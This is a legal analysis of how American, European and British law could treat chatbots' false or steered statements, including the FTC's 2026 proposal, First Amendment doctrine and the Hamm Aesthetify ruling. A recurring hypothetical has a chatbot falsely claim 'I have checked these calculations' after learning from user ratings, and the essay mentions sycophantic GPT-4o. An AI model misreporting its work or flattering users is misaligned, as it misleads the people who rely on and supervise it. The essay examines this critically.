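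OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, and the incidents in the lawsuits may all have happened before then. The states doubt that the new version is any safer. Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for families, reported in October that some of the new version's protections did not work as intended. A court may therefore have to decide whether to order changes to a product that OpenAI has already altered. That question hardly arose over Tesla's product name, which was eleven years old.

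No court appears to have ruled on the merits of Florida's case or the eight later ones. The eight states want civil penalties, damages and court orders that would change how ChatGPT works. Judges in different states could rule differently on the same kind of reply, and OpenAI would then have to run several versions of ChatGPT or follow the strictest order everywhere. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company would rather work with states on policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company".

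## The FTC's 2026 proposal on steered AI answers and the free-speech objection

The state lawsuits against OpenAI mostly treat its advertising and ChatGPT's replies as separate deceptions. The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, proposed on 1 July 2026, connects them. Under the proposal, a company may be acting illegally if it promises accurate answers in its marketing and then secretly trains its AI system to pursue some other aim. The FTC had political bias in mind, but its reasoning might also apply to chatbots that vouch for their own work, if the First Amendment allows it.

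In December 2025 President Trump gave the FTC until 11 March 2026 to explain how federal law affects state laws that require changes to AI models' "truthful outputs". On 10 March TechFreedom (2026), a technology think tank, was still asking the FTC to take public comments before issuing a statement. The FTC (2026) invited comments on its proposal in July, after a 2–0 vote, and stopped accepting them on 31 July. It does not appear to have adopted a final version. AI Law Wiki's *News FTC AI Policy Statement 2026* (2026) wrongly says the FTC issued the statement on 11 March, and The Criterion AI's *FTC AI Enforcement Playbook* also wrongly describes a finished policy, with four "pillars".

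### A promise in the marketing and a breach in the answers

Suppose a company advertises its chatbot as an accurate research tool. A student asks who invented a particular machine, and the chatbot names a forgotten engineer. It does so because the company has trained it to credit overlooked inventors, even when the evidence favours someone else. The FTC's argument against the company would have four steps:

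1. The company promised, openly or by implication, that the chatbot would aim for the best answer it could give.
2. The student reasonably expected it to do that.
3. The company deliberately trained the chatbot to pursue a different aim and did not tell the student.
4. The promise was therefore false, and it concerned something that matters to people who choose or rely on a chatbot.

On this theory, the company makes a promise in its marketing that the chatbot's answer breaks. The wrong name is evidence that the company misdescribed what it had built, not the deception itself. Florida goes further by treating the wording of ChatGPT's replies as a false representation by OpenAI.

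The FTC infers the promise partly from advertising. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) reports that the Commission quoted Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion". According to Inside Privacy (2026), a law firm's blog, the FTC also infers it from the nature of the product, since people use AI systems to solve problems and get information.

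The argument has to rely largely on the nature of the product, because the slogans are vague. "Truth-seeking" sounds like puffery, and OpenAI promises only effort when it says it is "working hard" to make its systems more reliable. But if selling a chatbot implies a promise of the best possible answers, almost every AI company makes that promise, whatever it advertises. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, objects that the Commission can't simply assume such a promise. Sayyed, who used to run the FTC's policy planning office, points out that under the 1983 policy an implied claim needs outside evidence, such as a survey, unless it is clear from the advertisement itself.

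The FTC's evidence about consumers is thin. The agency says they accept AI outputs without further fact-checking over 90% of the time. Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026) point out in *Comments of TechFreedom* that the figure comes from a Forbes article about an Anthropic report, which found that 8.7% of users checked important facts and claims in their conversations with Claude. That count presumably missed people who checked elsewhere, such as an accountant who went back to the ledger. Other users may not have checked because they were busy or had asked about something unimportant. The figure might point to overreliance, but it doesn't measure what people believe a company trained its model to do.

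### What the FTC would leave alone

Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* explains that the proposal targets deliberate design choices. The Commission would not treat ordinary mistakes as deception. If the student's chatbot named the wrong inventor because its training data were muddled, that would be a "hallucination", a false statement caused by the technology's limits.

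The FTC would also exempt some deliberate choices: refusals to produce material that the First Amendment doesn't protect, and limits that companies impose for cybersecurity. Sayyed thinks these exemptions may be sensible but finds no basis for them in the law of deception. A user blocked by an undisclosed safety rule also doesn't get what they asked for. Nearly all of the FTC's examples of illegal steering concern left-wing aims, such as "equity" or correcting "historical injustices".

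A company could also keep its unusual aim if it disclosed it clearly enough. The student's chatbot, for example, could go on crediting overlooked inventors if its maker told users about this aim. A sentence in the terms of service would not be enough, and the further a chatbot departs from what users expect, the more prominent and persistent the notice must be. By this standard, the line "ChatGPT can make mistakes" would not excuse secret steering, because it does not disclose the chatbot's aim.

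The possibility of disclosure weakens the part of the proposal that Trump ordered. The FTC argues that Colorado's revised AI law, due to take effect in January 2027, could push companies to distort accurate answers to avoid liability for discrimination. It adds that federal law overrides any state law that requires a company to deceive its customers. But Sayyed points out that a company could follow Colorado's law without deceiving its customers by telling them it was doing so. ICLE knows of no state law that makes it impossible for a company to comply with both state and federal law.

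### A chatbot that learned to oversell itself

The FTC does not discuss chatbots that exaggerate their own reliability without the company intending it. Suppose the accountant's chatbot writes "I have checked these calculations and they are correct" without running any check. It learned to make such claims from training on users' approval, and nobody at the company wanted it to.

The early steps of the FTC's argument fit well, since the company sells a tool for getting things right and the accountant expects it to try. The third step is difficult. *Truth Isn’t a Factory Setting* (2026), a critique by the law firm ZwillGen, describes the Commission's test as whether the company deliberately made its system's answers worse to serve some other aim. The company could answer that it collected ratings to improve its outputs. On that view, the false assurance is a technical failure, much like a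 hallucination.

The FTC could reply that the company deliberately trained the chatbot to win approval, which is a different aim from accuracy. The maker of the student's chatbot didn't choose the wrong inventor either, but it did choose the aim that led to that answer. The Commission also says a company's motives, including profit, are irrelevant, so the company couldn't defend itself by saying it wanted satisfied customers and had no political agenda.

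Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), three digital rights groups that want the FTC to withdraw its proposal, make a point that helps the FTC's case. They explain that no developer can turn a raw language model into a useful product without choosing which outputs to prefer. If so, behavior that results from those choices is hard to dismiss as a limit of the technology.

Much probably depends on what the company knew. Before it checks its model's claims, it has a decent case that the problem was an accident. Suppose it then compares 10,000 replies containing "I have checked" with its software's records and finds that no check took place in 3,000 of them. If it releases the model unchanged because users like it, it has knowingly put their approval ahead of accuracy. OpenAI's release of the flattering version of GPT-4o falls in between, since some of its staff thought the model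 felt off but nobody had measured sycophancy.

ZwillGen raises the opposite problem. Users prefer validation, so a developer that trains a model not to flatter them might seem to be steering it away from what they want. This objection is weak in the accountant's case, because someone who asks whether figures are correct wants an accurate answer. It is stronger when someone shows a chatbot a poem and hopes for encouragement.

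Disclosure would also be harder than in the inventor case. The company could say in a notice that it trained the chatbot partly on users' ratings and that the chatbot may sound surer than it should. But in the experiment on British policy issues, a label did little to reduce persuasion, while a card that reproduced the chatbot's instructions did reduce it. If training on ratings made a chatbot sound confident, there may be no such instruction to reproduce.

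The Commission may not need the steering theory. Under its 1983 test, a chatbot's false statement that "I have checked" could be a deceptive representation, whether or not anyone intended it. That case would be factually simpler, but it would bring the FTC closer to regulating what a chatbot says, which worried most commenters.

### Who decides what is accurate

Not every commenter was hostile to the proposal. FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), from a Washington think tank, treats the integrity of AI systems as a consumer protection issue because people now use them for legal, financial and medical help. But despite their quite different outlooks, ICLE, TechFreedom and the digital rights groups all warned the FTC about First Amendment problems.

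Szóka and colleagues argue that the FTC "cannot police claims of accuracy or objectivity without policing accuracy and objectivity". Their best example is Fox News's old slogan, "Fair and Balanced". In 2004 the FTC's chairman, Timothy Muris, declined to act on a petition against it because he saw no way to judge the slogan without judging the news. Encyclopedia publishers made even grander promises, and the Commission challenged their sales practices but not the content of their articles.

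The FTC answers that it would only hold companies to their own promises, and that they may pursue any aim they disclose. That is a reasonable account of consumer law, but it does not address the Fox example. To prove that a chatbot gave a slanted answer about a disputed historical event, the Commission would have to decide what an unslanted answer looked like.

A better reply comes from a case that Szóka and colleagues themselves cite. The FTC sued Agora Financial over a book that described a method for treating type 2 diabetes. The court refused to judge the book's medical theories but found two actionable claims in the advertising. Agora had said the method had nothing to do with diet, although part of it dealt only with diet. It had also called the method "scientifically proven" to reverse diabetes in 28 days, without any scientific testing.

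The chatbot's "I have checked these calculations" is the same kind of claim as Agora's "scientifically proven". Both assert that a test took place, and a court can determine whether it did without ruling on anything controversial. The important difference is that Agora made its claims in advertisements for the book, whereas the chatbot's sentence is part of the product. If Agora had printed "scientifically proven" only inside the book, the court might well have allowed it.

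The digital rights groups object that a language model has no neutral state for a developer to distort. ZwillGen illustrates the point by asking three chatbots to name the three most influential Americans of the 20th century. All three chose Franklin Roosevelt and Martin Luther King, but ChatGPT added Albert Einstein while Claude and Gemini added Henry Ford. Nobody could say which list was accurate. This is a serious problem for a rule about the "best" output, but not much of one for a rule about false statements of fact. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF accept that individual facts in a reply can be right or wrong.

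They also ask how people would react if the FTC told newspapers to change their editorial practices or print a warning about their ideology. Most Americans would rightly be outraged. The comparison works well for a chatbot's account of history but less well for its account of its own work. If a newspaper told subscribers that two editors had checked a story when nobody had, it would be misdescribing its service, and a regulator could say so without taking a view on the story itself.

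Their complaint about viewpoint discrimination is the hardest to answer. The First Amendment protects especially strongly against rules that single out one side of a political argument, as the FTC's examples do. The groups warn that a future Commission could use the same power against answers about climate science or vaccines. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, sees a similar danger in the FTC's February 2026 warning to Apple News that its selection of stories might deceive users.

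Sayyed offers the most promising fix. The Commission would apply its principle to any undisclosed aim, whatever its politics, but only to verifiable statements, such as a system's claim that it consulted the sources it named. This would abandon most of what the White House wanted but keep the part most useful to supervisors, because a claim to have checked a memo is easy to verify from the company's records.

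### Disclaimers, competition and false speech

ICLE gives more weight to what companies already tell their users. Besides OpenAI and Anthropic, it cites warnings about inaccurate output from xAI, Google, DeepSeek and Gab AI, and it doubts that a vague slogan could outweigh them. It also expects competition to work against unreliable chatbots. Google, for example, quickly revised its chatbot after an outcry over ideologically slanted output.

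These arguments are good against a claim that chatbots promise perfection but weaker against a specific assurance. The accountant may know that outputs "may not always be accurate" and still believe that the chatbot checked these particular sums. The warning could even make the assurance more persuasive by giving the accountant a reason to want a check. Competition works when customers notice the failure. Many people saw Google's mistakes, but only the accountant saw the sentence about the memo. In the experiment by Jones, Wong and colleagues, students who never learned the right answers were no warier of an assistant that had always been wrong.

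ICLE's constitutional argument is stronger. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law used to prosecute a man who falsely claimed to hold the Medal of Honor. Falsehood alone does not remove First Amendment protection. So if a chatbot's false sentence is ordinary speech, the FTC can't punish it merely for being untrue.

According to Szóka and colleagues, the FTC "scarcely mentions the First Amendment". ICLE found one footnote in which the FTC says that a law restricting truthful speech because it might lead someone else to discriminate would be unconstitutional. The FTC used the First Amendment there to criticise state laws, but did not apply it to its own proposal.

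### When a chatbot's reply is commercial speech

The FTC can avoid most of these difficulties if the reply is commercial speech. In *Central Hudson* (1980), a case about New York's ban on promotional advertising by electric utilities, the Supreme Court set out a test for restrictions on such speech. Commercial speech that is misleading or promotes something illegal gets no protection. To restrict other commercial speech, the government has to show that it has a substantial interest and that its rule directly advances that interest and is no more extensive than necessary.

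A ban on false claims of checking would pass this test at once, because such claims are misleading. Banning all claims of checking would probably fail at the last step, because it would also stop a chatbot from truthfully telling the accountant which figures it had recalculated, which would help the accountant decide what to check first.

Deciding which replies are commercial is harder. When speech does more than propose a transaction, courts turn to *Bolger v. Youngs Drug Products* (1983), in which a condom manufacturer had mailed pamphlets about sexually transmitted disease. The Supreme Court found that the pamphlets were commercial speech because, together, three features supported that conclusion: they were advertisements, they referred to a specific product, and the company had an economic motive for sending them. No single feature was enough on its own.

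Szóka and colleagues describe an economic motive as a necessary element. This goes further than *Bolger*, where the Court said in a footnote that commercial speech need not have all three features. Here is how the test might apply to four replies:

| Chatbot's reply | Is it an advertisement? | Does it refer to a specific product? | Is there an economic motive? | Commercial speech? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
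| Invitation to upgrade to a paid plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Almost certainly |
| Advice to buy a kettle whose maker secretly paid | Yes, in disguise | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| "I have checked these calculations" | Not in the usual sense | Arguably, the chatbot itself | Indirect | Unclear |
| List of influential Americans | No | No | Indirect | Almost certainly not |

ChatGPT's "lab partners" message to Allan Brooks belongs in the first row. The second row involves hidden sponsorship, and even Szóka and colleagues accept that the FTC may act against that.

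The chatbot's sentence to the accountant is a difficult case because it both answers a question and describes a product the company sells. A lawyer for the FTC would say that it vouches for the service to a monthly subscriber. The company's lawyer would say that the accountant asked about a memo, not a subscription, and that almost everything a business publishes has some economic motive. The company probably has the stronger argument under *Bolger* as it stands, because the sentence looks so little like an advertisement. A court could reasonably side with the FTC if the company had trained its chatbot to reassure people who were thinking of cancelling.

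If the sentence is not commercial speech, the government can still punish fraud. But ICLE points out that fraud generally requires someone to know that a statement is false or misleading and to intend that others rely on it. That knowledge and intent seem to be missing when a chatbot learns from ratings to give false reassurance. The FTC doesn't have to prove intent under the 1983 policy, so it would have a much easier case if the sentence were commercial speech.

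The distinction also affects disclosures. The government may require businesses to give purely factual and uncontroversial information about what they sell. "No calculation was run for this answer" would qualify. A notice that a chatbot is not designed to give the best possible answer would be much more doubtful, because the chatbot's maker may sincerely believe that its design choices improve the answers. Sayyed would let companies describe their aims in their own words.

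### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The free-speech objection depends on a chatbot's replies being speech, and one federal judge has declined to assume that they are. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself in February 2024. He had spent months talking to the company's chatbot characters. The company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment protected the characters' replies and its users' right to receive them.

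On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in Orlando, let most of the case continue. She accepted that the company could rely on its users' rights, but she was not prepared to hold at that stage that the replies were speech, because the company had not explained why words put together by a language model should count. She also allowed product liability claims about the app's design, rather than the ideas in its replies, and a claim under the same deceptive practices Act that Florida is now using against OpenAI.

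*Garcia* helps regulators but is a weak precedent. It was a preliminary ruling by one trial judge, who left the question open. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed it, and no appeals court appears to have decided the question since.

Other decisions favour the companies. In 2014 a federal judge in New York held that the First Amendment protected Baidu, a Chinese search engine, from a lawsuit over its exclusion of pro-democracy material. ICLE argues that chatbots deserve at least as much protection. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated social media companies' choices about which posts to display as expression, and said the government may not rebalance them. In *Chiles v. Salazar* (March 2026), the Court gave strong protection to what a licensed counsellor tells a client in private. That makes it hard for a state to argue that one-to-one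 advice isn't speech, at least when a person gives it.

It is less certain that the same protection covers advice from a language model. ICLE cites Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody*, in which she wrote that the First Amendment protects only functions that are "inherently expressive". Sayyed notes that she also questioned there whether any human being has made an expressive choice when a company leaves its decisions to a language model.

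That doubt makes it hard for the maker of the accountant's chatbot to argue both that the FTC's proposal doesn't cover it and that its editorial judgement is protected. The first argument works better if nobody chose the false sentence about checking, and the second works better if somebody did. The maker could still rely on the accountant's right to receive information, as Character Technologies did with its users, but it would then have to explain how a false assurance was useful to the accountant.

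## European and British law, and supervisors who are not consumers

Whether a chatbot's reply resembles an advertisement may matter a lot in the United States. It matters less in the European Union, where the main consumer law covers what a company does when supplying a product as well as when promoting it. But that law protects only consumers, and people are not consumers when they check an AI system's work as part of their job.

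Suppose a teacher pays for a chatbot and uses it at home to prepare a tax return. Suppose also that a payroll clerk's employer has bought an AI agent, a system that carries out a series of tasks by itself. The agent prepares the monthly payroll, and the clerk has to approve it before anyone gets paid. The teacher and the clerk both read on screen, "I have checked this and you can rely on it," but no check took place in either case.

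### What the consumer directive covers

The European Parliament and Council's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005) requires member states to prohibit unfair commercial practices. A commercial practice is almost anything a trader does, states or leaves out, including advertising, that is "directly connected with the promotion, sale or supply of a product" to consumers. The rules apply before, during and after a transaction. The amended text in *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD)* counts digital services and digital content as products.

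The teacher's chatbot is a digital service, and the company supplies its replies in return for the monthly fee. A false statement in a reply therefore fits the definition fairly well. The directive also lists the subjects on which a trader must not mislead people, including the results they can expect from a product and any "tests or checks carried out on the product". A completed tax return is part of what the service produces, so a company's lawyer would have only a weak argument that this phrase covers checks on the chatbot but not on the return.

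The rules on proof would help too. A court can order a company to stop an unfair practice without evidence that anyone lost money or that the company was careless. It can also require the company to show that a factual claim is accurate, and treat the claim as false if the company does not. The teacher cannot see whether the chatbot ran a check, but the company may have a record of it.

### A chatbot that promoted two doctors

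A German court has held a company responsible for its chatbot's false statements. Aesthetify, a beauty treatment business, has two managing directors who are doctors and appear in public as "Dr. Rick" and "Dr. Nick". In April 2025 someone asked the company's website chatbot whether the two men were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The chatbot replied that they were, although neither had completed any specialist training, and offered to book an appointment. When asked further questions, it called them specialists in "aesthetic medicine" and "aesthetic treatments", two titles that do not exist.

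The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued Aesthetify, and on 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled in the association's favour. The judgment, which the association has published, deals with several defences that other companies are likely to try. Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, so no human had decided to make the statements. It also argued that a contractor had trained the chatbot only on the company's own web pages and similar material, which contained no false claims about the two men.

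The judges accepted that nobody had chosen the chatbot's individual answers, but Aesthetify had chosen to run it and could influence its answers. After the association complained, the company had stopped the false claims by instructing the chatbot to answer neutrally and adding a filter that suppressed the German word for a medical specialist. The court therefore regarded the chatbot as a technical tool that Aesthetify used to talk to customers, and its answers as the company's own commercial practice. *A chatbot gone astray*, a commentary by the law firm HÄRTING, concludes from the ruling that a company is responsible as long as it has enough influence over the system.

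This reasoning should apply more strongly to a company that trains its own model, since it has more control over its chatbot than a clinic that puts one on its website. But the problem might be harder for that company to fix. Aesthetify could filter out one word, whereas a general-purpose chatbot can claim to have checked something in hundreds of ways, and many of those claims will be true.

Aesthetify also argued that people know chatbots make mistakes and would look up the doctors' profiles. The judges replied that many consumers trust a computer's answer more than a person's, because they think machines make fewer errors, and that the company would hardly have installed a chatbot if its customers distrusted it. They cited no survey for this, and a business might install a chatbot to save on staff. Still, their conclusion fits the medical experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues, in which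 people accepted most of the wrong answers that expressed no uncertainty.

DLA Piper (2026) says the ruling is consistent with a Canadian decision from 2024, and sees the two cases as early signs that judges will treat a chatbot's statements like any other text on a company's website. It is too soon to be sure, because the Hamm court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice and the judgment was not yet final in June 2026, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026). The judges also left open what happens when a user's leading question prompts the false answer, which would matter a lot with a system that tends to agree with people.

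### Keeping a subscription and skipping a check

Aesthetify's chatbot was offering appointments to possible customers, so it was easy to see how a false answer might affect a sale. The teacher has already bought their chatbot. Under the directive, a false statement is misleading only if it is likely to make the average consumer take a "transactional decision" that they would not otherwise have taken. Such a decision can be about buying, paying for, keeping or getting rid of a product, or about using a contractual right connected with it, and it includes a decision not to act.

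The teacher reads the chatbot's assurance and files the tax return without redoing the sums. That decision could lead to a penalty from the tax office, but on a plain reading the directive does not cover it, because it is not a decision about the chatbot as a product.

The teacher's case has to rest on some other decision. The teacher may have been about to cancel after an embarrassing mistake by the chatbot, but kept paying because the new reply sounded careful. Or the teacher may have had a right to a refund for faulty work and not claimed it, believing the work was sound. Either would be a transactional decision. A regulator would only have to show that the sentence was likely to affect such decisions among average consumers, not that it affected this teacher's.

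In *Trento Sviluppo v AGCM* (2013), the EU's Court of Justice read the term broadly to include any decision directly related to whether to buy a product. Local Government Lawyer gives entering a shop as the court's example. But a person who skips a check is not about to buy something, as a person entering a shop may be. The FTC's test is more useful here because it can cover what people do with a product after buying it.

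### Advertisements aimed at businesses

The clerk's employer is a business, so a different law applies to claims that sellers make to it. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2006/114/EC* (2006) protects traders against misleading advertising. It defines advertising as a representation in any form, made in the course of business "in order to promote the supply of goods or services". The European Commission (2012) calls this definition very broad, and it covers marketing beyond classic advertisements.

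The purpose of the message therefore matters much more than its form. If the maker of the payroll agent prints "I have checked this and you can rely on it" in a magazine for finance directors, it is plainly trying to sell the agent, but when the agent puts the same words at the top of a payroll report, it is reporting on a task. A reassuring report may also help the maker keep its customer, but if that made it advertising, almost everything a business product displays would be advertising too.

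| Where the sentence appears | Who reads it | EU directive that probably applies |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisement to the public | The teacher | Unfair Commercial Practices Directive |
| Advertisement in a trade magazine | The clerk's employer | Directive 2006/114/EC |
| Chatbot's reply during use | The teacher | Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, if the reply is likely to affect a transactional decision |
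| Agent's report on the payroll | The clerk | Neither |

### The clerk who approves the payroll

The consumer directive does not cover the clerk, because a consumer is someone acting for purposes outside their trade, business, craft or profession. Nor does it cover the accountant with the tax memo or a van driver whose employer supplies a vehicle with partial driving automation. The driver is a consumer when using their own car, with the same software, for private trips at the weekend.

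The European Parliament and Council chose to leave dealings between traders out of the consumer directive. This makes some sense, because a company that buys payroll software can test it, compare suppliers and ask a lawyer to read the contract, which few teachers can do. But the clerk did none of those things and may never have seen the contract. On the last Friday of the month, the clerk has to approve 400 payments after reading a sentence that makes checking them seem unnecessary.

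If the payroll is wrong, the employer can look to its contract with the supplier. The contract may include a promise about accuracy or a limit on the supplier's liability. It may also require the employer to have a person review the agent's work, in which case the supplier can argue that the clerk should have caught the error, even though the supplier's own product reported no errors. The clerk is not a party to the contract and usually can't enforce it.

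The clerk's protection comes mostly from the employer. Employers in the EU have to protect their workers' health and safety, which matters for the van driver but does little for a clerk whose mistake costs money. Employment law may protect the clerk from unfair dismissal or from having to pay for the error. These rules affect who bears the loss afterwards, but they give the supplier no direct reason to stop its agent from claiming to have made checks that it hasn't. If the employer built the agent, there is no supplier to complain about.

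Member states generally can't set stricter rules than the consumer directive on how businesses treat consumers, but they can regulate dealings between businesses, and Germany does. According to the Hamm judgment, Germany's law on unfair competition covers misleading practices aimed at consumers "or other market participants", including while a company is carrying out a contract. That might allow a competitor or a trade association to act against the maker of the payroll agent for misleading its business customers. The claimant would still have to show an effect on a business decision, such as whether to renew the contract, and the clerk would benefit only indirectly.

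American law leaves much the same gap, though its limits are less clear. The FTC has acted for small businesses deceived by sellers, so it might help an employer misled by a sales pitch, but the clerk bought nothing. The FTC also warned companies about manipulative uses of generative AI in a post, but its examples were financial offers, purchases in games and attempts to cancel services, all of which involve customers. An American clerk, too, would depend mainly on the employer and its contract.

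### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act does protect people at work from what an AI system tells them, because it refers to "a person or a group of persons" rather than to consumers. It prohibits anyone from selling or using an AI system that works on people without their awareness or uses "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" (quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*). The ban covers only what AI systems do, so it doesn't apply to a misleading billboard that a person wrote, however dangerous.

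The thresholds are high. The technique must have the aim or the effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour by appreciably weakening their ability to make an informed decision. It must cause them to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or to other people.

The clerk might have a case if the agent's error left 400 people without a month's pay, but not if it rounded their wages down by a few cents. Someone would also have to show that the clerk would otherwise have checked the payroll, because the agent's statement made no difference if the clerk approves every payroll unread. Allan Brooks, whom ChatGPT encouraged for three weeks, would have a stronger argument about harm if he lived in Europe, although OpenAI would no doubt dispute the cause.

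On 4 February 2025, two days after the ban took effect, the European Commission published guidelines on it. The guidelines are not binding, as the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices* points out, but courts are likely to take them seriously. Authorities have been able to impose penalties since August 2025, according to Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices*.

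The guidelines matter most for systems that nobody meant to be manipulative. Freshfields, another law firm, explains that the Commission considers a technique purposefully manipulative if it is designed to influence or control people's behaviour or "objectively" aims to, but that incidental manipulation may fall outside the ban in some conditions. Deception includes presenting false information with the aim *or the effect* of deceiving people. The Commission's example is a chatbot that uses a synthetic voice to impersonate a friend or relative.

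If a model learns from users' ratings to say "I have checked" when it has not, that statement could therefore count as deceptive even if the model's maker never wanted it. The maker would reply that the falsehood was incidental. The guidelines give that argument some support, but less if the maker knew about the problem, which also matters under the FTC's proposal.

The guidelines are fairly relaxed about companion chatbots. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* lists companionship systems designed to make users more engaged among those unlikely to cause significant harm, provided that they don't use manipulative or deceptive practices. This doesn't settle whether the techniques for keeping users engaged are themselves manipulative, as critics of these systems say. Similarly, under the guidelines, using AI to personalise advertisements is not inherently manipulative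 if the advertiser obeys the ban and the rules on data protection, consumer protection and digital services.

Article 5(1)(a) covers supervisors who are not consumers, but only in the worst cases. An agent that slightly overstates its reliability to thousands of clerks could do a lot of damage in total without any single case looking serious enough for the article to apply. The AI Act also has separate duties on human oversight of high-risk systems.

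### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing the consumer directive with a regulation, the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), which would apply in all 27 member states without national versions. It would carry over the old rules and add new ones on manipulative design. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, can both amend the proposal, but neither had taken a position when the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) described it the next day. Companies would have to comply 12 months after the regulation entered into force.

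A small change to a definition could make a real difference for the teacher. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, point out that Article 3(3) would make continuing to use a service a transactional decision, which they regard as a clarification of how the law already works. A regulator would then only need to show that the chatbot's false assurance was likely to keep people using the chatbot, which is much easier to believe than that it was likely to affect a payment or a cancellation. Filing the return unchecked would still not count by itself.

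Article 10 would also forbid any trader to design or run an online interface in a way likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. Lawmakers were thinking mainly of "dark patterns", such as a cancel button that is hard to find. It is debatable whether the wording of a chatbot's replies is part of its interface's design. If it is, a company might break the rule by training its model to reassure people. Florida makes a similar argument that OpenAI's design of ChatGPT is unfair.

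In some cross-border cases, the Commission could itself fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, or €600 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion. By comparison, Aesthetify faces up to €250,000 each time it breaks the Hamm court's order.

The proposal also contains rules for AI agents that make contracts on a consumer's behalf. *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, a Czech trade article by Dolejš, describes three settings: the consumer could approve every contract, approve only certain kinds, or let the agent act alone. When asking for approval, the agent would first have to state basic information, including the price and the seller's identity.

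A consumer who approves an agent's purchases is a supervisor, so these rules are more relevant here than most consumer law. Under them, the consumer would learn what the agent was about to buy, but not necessarily whether it had done what it claimed, such as comparing twenty offers before recommending one. The general rules on misleading statements would have to cover such claims. Sibony and colleagues think it is not yet clear whether the proposal protects consumers well enough where AI agents are involved.

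None of this would help the payroll clerk, because the proposal still covers only practices aimed at consumers. In May, DSA Observatory's *Policy Brief DFA* (2026) argued for a broader version, in which "commercial practices" would include every influence, design and interaction that people meet online. But it too was concerned with the "citizen-consumer", so even that version might have left out the clerk's work on an employer's system.

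### Britain's offences for marketing cars

Britain is no longer bound by EU law, but its consumer rules grew out of the same directive. Local Government Lawyer notes that Britain's earlier regulations defined a transactional decision in almost identical terms. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 replaced those regulations in April 2025 but kept the same broad approach. The teacher would have a similar case in London, with a similar weakness.

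Parliament went further for cars with the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which sets up a system for authorising vehicles that can drive themselves and creates two criminal offences to stop businesses from marketing other vehicles as if they could. The government can reserve terms for authorised vehicles, and a business would commit the first offence if it used a reserved term to promote or supply any other vehicle. It would commit the second if its communications were likely to confuse people about whether a vehicle could drive itself safely and legally on British roads.

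Together, these offences cover most of what California objected to in Tesla's marketing. In 2025 the government consulted on which terms to reserve, and "self-driving" was an obvious candidate. If it reserves that term, a carmaker probably could not call a partly automated car "Full Self-Driving", and adding "(Supervised)" might not make the name legal. The offence of causing confusion would apply to a video of a man with his hands on his knees even if it used no reserved term.

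The offences do not appear to be in force yet. The government has said it aims to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027. Until then, regulators have to rely on general consumer law, and drivers in Britain can still see the kind of marketing the Act is meant to stop.

The offences are less certain to cover a message from the car itself, such as Tesla's reported "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD". A business presumably wrote the message, and it looks like promotion if the driver has to subscribe to FSD. A prosecutor would still have to show that it was likely to confuse drivers about whether the car could drive itself. Tesla would have a partial defence, because "stay focused" means that the driver should keep paying attention.

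A different problem would arise if a driver asked a car's voice assistant whether it was all right to look at a phone for a few minutes, and it answered, "Yes, I can handle this road." Parliament wanted to prevent exactly this confusion. But if the driver had bought the car two years earlier, the carmaker could say that the answer had nothing to do with promoting or supplying the car. The prosecutor would have a stronger reply if the driver paid for the software every month, because the carmaker would still be supplying it.

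The carmaker could also argue that it never made the statement, since no employee wrote or approved it. The Hamm court rejected that argument when deciding whether to order a company to stop, but a British criminal court would not have to follow that ruling. Judges are usually reluctant to stretch a criminal offence to cover something Parliament may not have considered.

The British offences have one advantage over the EU's consumer directive because they concern vehicle users, whether or not they are consumers. They could therefore apply when a carmaker's claims confuse a van driver at work.
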